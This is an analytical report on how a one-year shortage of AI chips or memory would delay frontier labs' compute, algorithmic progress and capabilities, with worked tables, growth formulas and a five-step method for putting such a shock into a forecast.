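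These figures assume that the world's stock resumes its old growth rate from the lower level, going from 260 units to 780 in the second year instead of from 300 to 900. That is reasonable if the shortage also reduces the industry's income and investment. After a fire at one plant, however, factories might return to their original production plan. They would then add 600 units in the second year, the stock would reach 860, and the delay would shrink to half a month. If they also made up the 40 missing units, there would be no delay.

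### When the delay keeps growing

Even a permanent loss of 20% of planned output would not put the lab much further behind. Its stock would settle at about 80% of the plan, a gap equal to 1.9 months of growth. A lower growth rate is far more damaging because the lab falls further behind every year.

| | Level due in 1 year | Level due in 2 years | Level due in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year 20% cut, then old growth rate | 1.4 months late | 1.4 months late | 1.4 months late |
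| New chips always 20% below plan | 1.4 months late | 1.8 months late | 1.9 months late |
| Growth falls from fourfold to threefold a year | 3.1 months late | 6.3 months late | 12.6 months late |

The scenario in the last row could happen without any accident at a factory. Epoch AI points out that once the top labs use most of the world's compute, their growth depends more directly on total chip production. A lab that has been quadrupling its compute while the world's stock triples would then have to slow down. Forecasters who don't separate that slowdown from the shock will blame a memory shortage for a delay that would have come anyway.

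### The time-horizon model

So far the delays are in compute, and a forecaster usually wants to know about capabilities. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two in their time-horizon model, which starts from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is again the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, C is training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and E experiment compute. F is an unspecified function, β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. With training and experiments in fixed proportions, this gives the constant c that links growth in the time horizon to growth in research compute:

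c = (∂ log Y / ∂ log C) × (1 + λ/β)

c stays constant only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. They do not treat the test as decisive, because the line flattened slightly for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

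Their forecast uses OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, which they reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030. Projected compute grows at nearly the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone slips by seven years. Harder milestones slip more because most of the progress towards them happens in the slow period.

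If returns to training compute flatten, the delays get longer. In that version of the model, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

These figures come from a lasting fall in growth, so they don't apply to a one-year shock. For a single shock, the constant c drops out. The lab's compute follows its old path 1.4 months late, and the time horizon does too once the algorithms have adjusted. The delay in capabilities cannot exceed 1.4 months if no use of compute falls further behind than that, researchers and other inputs stay on schedule, and extra compute never slows progress. This holds even if AI is speeding up its own development, although a month's delay then means a larger loss of capabilities.

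The model assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate, which fits recent data less well. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. If the extra growth comes from something other than compute, the delay is shorter than 1.4 months. Compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the OpenAI data, so a 15% loss of compute would shorten the time horizon by roughly 15%. At tenfold growth a year, the lab would make up the loss in about 0.8 months.

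### How AI 2027 represents compute

The compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, projects that chip production will grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by packaging and HBM, and that each chip's efficiency will improve 1.35-fold a year. Together these give the 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of compute. The forecast put that stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million.

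A forecaster can model a memory shock by lowering the production figures. Factories are forecast to make 25 million H100e in 2026, bringing the stock to 40 million. Losing 20% of that output would leave the stock at 35 million, a delay of about 1.7 months at the growth rate forecast for 2027.

The effect of a shortage also depends on how a lab divides its compute. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use about 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for synthetic data, 5% to 10% for running AI researchers, and roughly 20% each for training runs and outside customers. If that company lost 10% of its compute and took the whole cut from customers, their compute would fall by half. At a lab that uses half of its compute for customers, the same choice would reduce customer compute by only a fifth. Labs that move compute from customers to research therefore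 have less customer compute to cut in a later shortage.

The AI Futures model, which succeeded the AI 2027 forecasts, treats experiments, training and AI researchers separately, so a forecaster can set a separate loss for each rather than assume that a lab divides a shortage evenly.

### A protected final run can still cost progress

If a lab cuts experiments to keep its final runs at full size, it trains on time, but with algorithms that have improved less than planned.

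Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, restates as

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is research compute. With 10% less research compute, progress runs at 0.9^0.45 = 0.954 of its normal speed, or 4.6% slower. Over a year, the lab loses about half a month of software progress.

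The resulting delay to the lab's models depends on how much of their improvement comes from software. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. In that case, a shortage of research compute matters more than a smaller final training run.

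Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gains at about sixfold a year, meaning that a given capability takes about a sixth as much training compute as it did a year earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier estimates from threefold to tenfold. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and that better training data may account for most of the gains.

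The earlier example of a lab that needs 100 units of compute and gets 90 shows why the pace matters. Suppose the shortage lasts a year and the lab's final runs normally grow fourfold a year. The table gives the delay in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithm quality.

| How the lab divides the loss | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
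| Every use cut by 10% | 0.8 months | 0.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Final runs and customers protected, other research cut by 22% | 0.6 months | 0.7 months | 0.8 months |
| All research protected, customers cut by 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting the final run works better for the lab than cutting everything equally when algorithmic progress is slow, but worse when progress is fast, because the lab gives up too many experiments. The loss from missed experiments also lasts longer. The lab can make up for a smaller run by doing the next one at full size, but it still has to do the experiments it missed.

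Greenblatt's formula probably overstates the loss in one respect. Its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for parallel projects duplicating each other's work, which makes each additional project less valuable. If a 1% increase in total research effort speeds up progress by only 0.7%, a 10% cut in research compute slows it by 3.3% instead of 4.6%.

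The exponent on compute may be too low, though. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a lab spends efficiently, each input's share of its budget should equal that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute makes up the rest, its exponent would be 0.67, and a 10% cut in compute would slow progress by 6.8%.

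### What sped up Anthropic in 2026

The best recent evidence on what drives progress inside a lab comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company has been improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

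METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasters of chip shortages need that analysis most.

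Karthik Tadepalli replied that METR had ruled out training compute but not research compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the lab has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the gain (in logarithms) coming from AI and 45% from compute. If AI gets 55% of METR's 80%, it accounts for 44% of the acceleration.

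The two accounts lead to different forecasts for a shortage. Suppose Anthropic doubled its speed by doubling both research labour and research compute relative to trend. If scarce chips had kept research compute on its old trend, progress would have sped up only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times. On METR's account, research compute did not rise above trend, so labour would have had to rise about 3.5-fold to double the speed, and a shortage that only prevented extra compute would not have slowed progress.

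Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra chip costs the lab the same as the last, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, reports that AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That rise would be very steep in a normal year, but not in a shortage in which most chips are under contract.

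Another possibility is that most of Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than a result of AI researchers or extra experiments. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that has run since 2024, notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still weak. Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. If so, we can learn little from the 2026 data about how a lab would cope with fewer chips.

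### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A shortage of research compute would cause little delay if labs could replace experiments with more careful thought. Researchers might choose better experiments, or run small ones and extrapolate. But some advances show clear benefits only at scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use. It brought little benefit to the small models used to test it in 2019 but became important as models grew. A lab that can run only small experiments could easily discard such an idea.

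Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, 2.58 and about zero, fall on opposite sides of 1. This difference is decisive in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips, but a calculation with Greenblatt's weights shows that it matters much less for a small cut in compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown from a 10% cut in research compute | Slowdown from a 50% cut |
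|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to replace) | 4.6% | 24% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 4.6% | 27% |
| 0.1 (very hard to replace) | 5.8% | 45% |

The dispute over how easily compute can be replaced matters more as AI adds research labour. If labour has doubled while compute has stayed the same, a 10% cut in compute slows progress by about 3.5% when compute is easy to replace, and by 10% when it is very hard to replace, because the lab then has more ideas than it can test.

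Research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would have required speeding up researchers four- to ninefold at first, and perhaps tenfold by now, because ideas get harder to find. Her calculation gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Kwa (2026) concludes from the growth in Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Greenblatt was more sceptical before METR's assessment. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he judged a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

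AI researchers also run on chips. If a lab has 10% less compute for both experiments and AI researchers, and AI does half of the research work, total labour falls by 5% and software progress slows by 7.3%. If AI does all of the work, progress slows by 10%. Automation could therefore make a lab more dependent on its chips, even though AI researchers make each experiment more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest how labs could improve it. A lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or run the experiment more cheaply with AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. They also found no data on how much labs spend on running AI for research.

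### What could lengthen or shorten the delay

Lost revenue could delay a lab more than the missing chips themselves. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which revenue pays for compute, which brings in more revenue. Suppose the shielded lab ends the first year with 380.5 units and had planned to add 1,200 in the second. It ends the second year 0.1 months behind if it gets them all, but 0.9 months behind if serving fewer customers has reduced its income and it buys 12% less. But a shortage that affects every lab would raise prices for customers, so revenue should fall by a smaller percentage than the compute that serves them.

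Weaker rivals could slow the leader too. Epoch AI notes that developers with little compute find it harder to run experiments. In the first case of the elasticity model, other buyers lose about 26% of their new chips. A rival whose compute was due to triple would end the year with 17% less than planned, and by Greenblatt's formula its software progress would then be about 8% slower. The leader would have fewer outside ideas to copy and face less competition. The effect on the leader is probably small if it finds most of its own improvements, and it takes time to appear.

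AI could also spread more slowly even if new models arrive on time. If a lab protects all its research compute and cuts the compute for customers by 20%, its capacity to serve them falls 1.9 months behind, assuming fourfold growth per year. This delay matters more than the date of the next model for forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or business.

More efficient use of chips could shorten the delay. A lab that is 15% short of compute needs about 18% more work from each chip to make up for it. AI can help with this kind of engineering. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. But if a forecast already includes rapid algorithmic progress, these gains can't be counted again,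 and only extra efficiency work prompted by the shortage will shorten the delay.

New supply helps if the lab receives some of its missing chips before it needs them for a final run, which is more likely after a packaging fault than after a memory fault.

### How to enter a shock in a forecast

A forecaster can give final training runs, other research and inference separate pass-through ratios, each with a range, because a single percentage for "AI compute" hides the differences between them. The ranges below are judgements based on the worked cases, not measurements. They apply to a one-year 20% cut in supply and a lab that had planned to quadruple the compute for each use.

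| Use | Pass-through ratio: low, central, high | Delay in compute: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0, 0.3, 1.4 months |
| Other research | 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 | 0.3, 0.7, 2.0 months |
| Inference | 0.3, 0.8, 1.7 | 0.4, 1.1, 2.5 months |

For a lab that uses 5% of its compute for final runs, 45% for other research and 50% for customers, these ratios average about 0.2 (low), 0.6 (central) and 1.5 (high). The central figure is well above the 0.32 of the simplest elasticity case because rival labs also bid and much of the supply is under contract. The high figure applies to a lab that depends on the supplier with the fault.

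A forecaster can then enter the shock in five steps:

1. Estimate the loss of finished accelerators, with a start and an end date, after allowing for spare parts and slack in the supply chain.
2. Choose a range for the lab's overall ratio and divide its loss among the three uses so that the parts add up.
3. Convert each loss of new chips into a loss of stock, using the lab's own growth rate.
4. Put each result into the matching input of the model. If the model has only one input for compute, use all research compute, including final runs.
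5. Add lost revenue and any lasting fall in growth separately, since they can outweigh the original shock.

The uncertainties are correlated. A lab that depends on the affected supplier is likely to have high ratios for all three uses, while a lab that protects its research will have a low ratio for research and a high one for inference. Drawing each ratio independently would make the overall forecast look more certain than it is.

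Estimating the date of a particular model also requires checking whether its final run depends on a specific data centre. If a lab has designed its next final run for a new data centre whose chips arrive four months late, that run could start four months late even if the lab is only two weeks behind on total compute.
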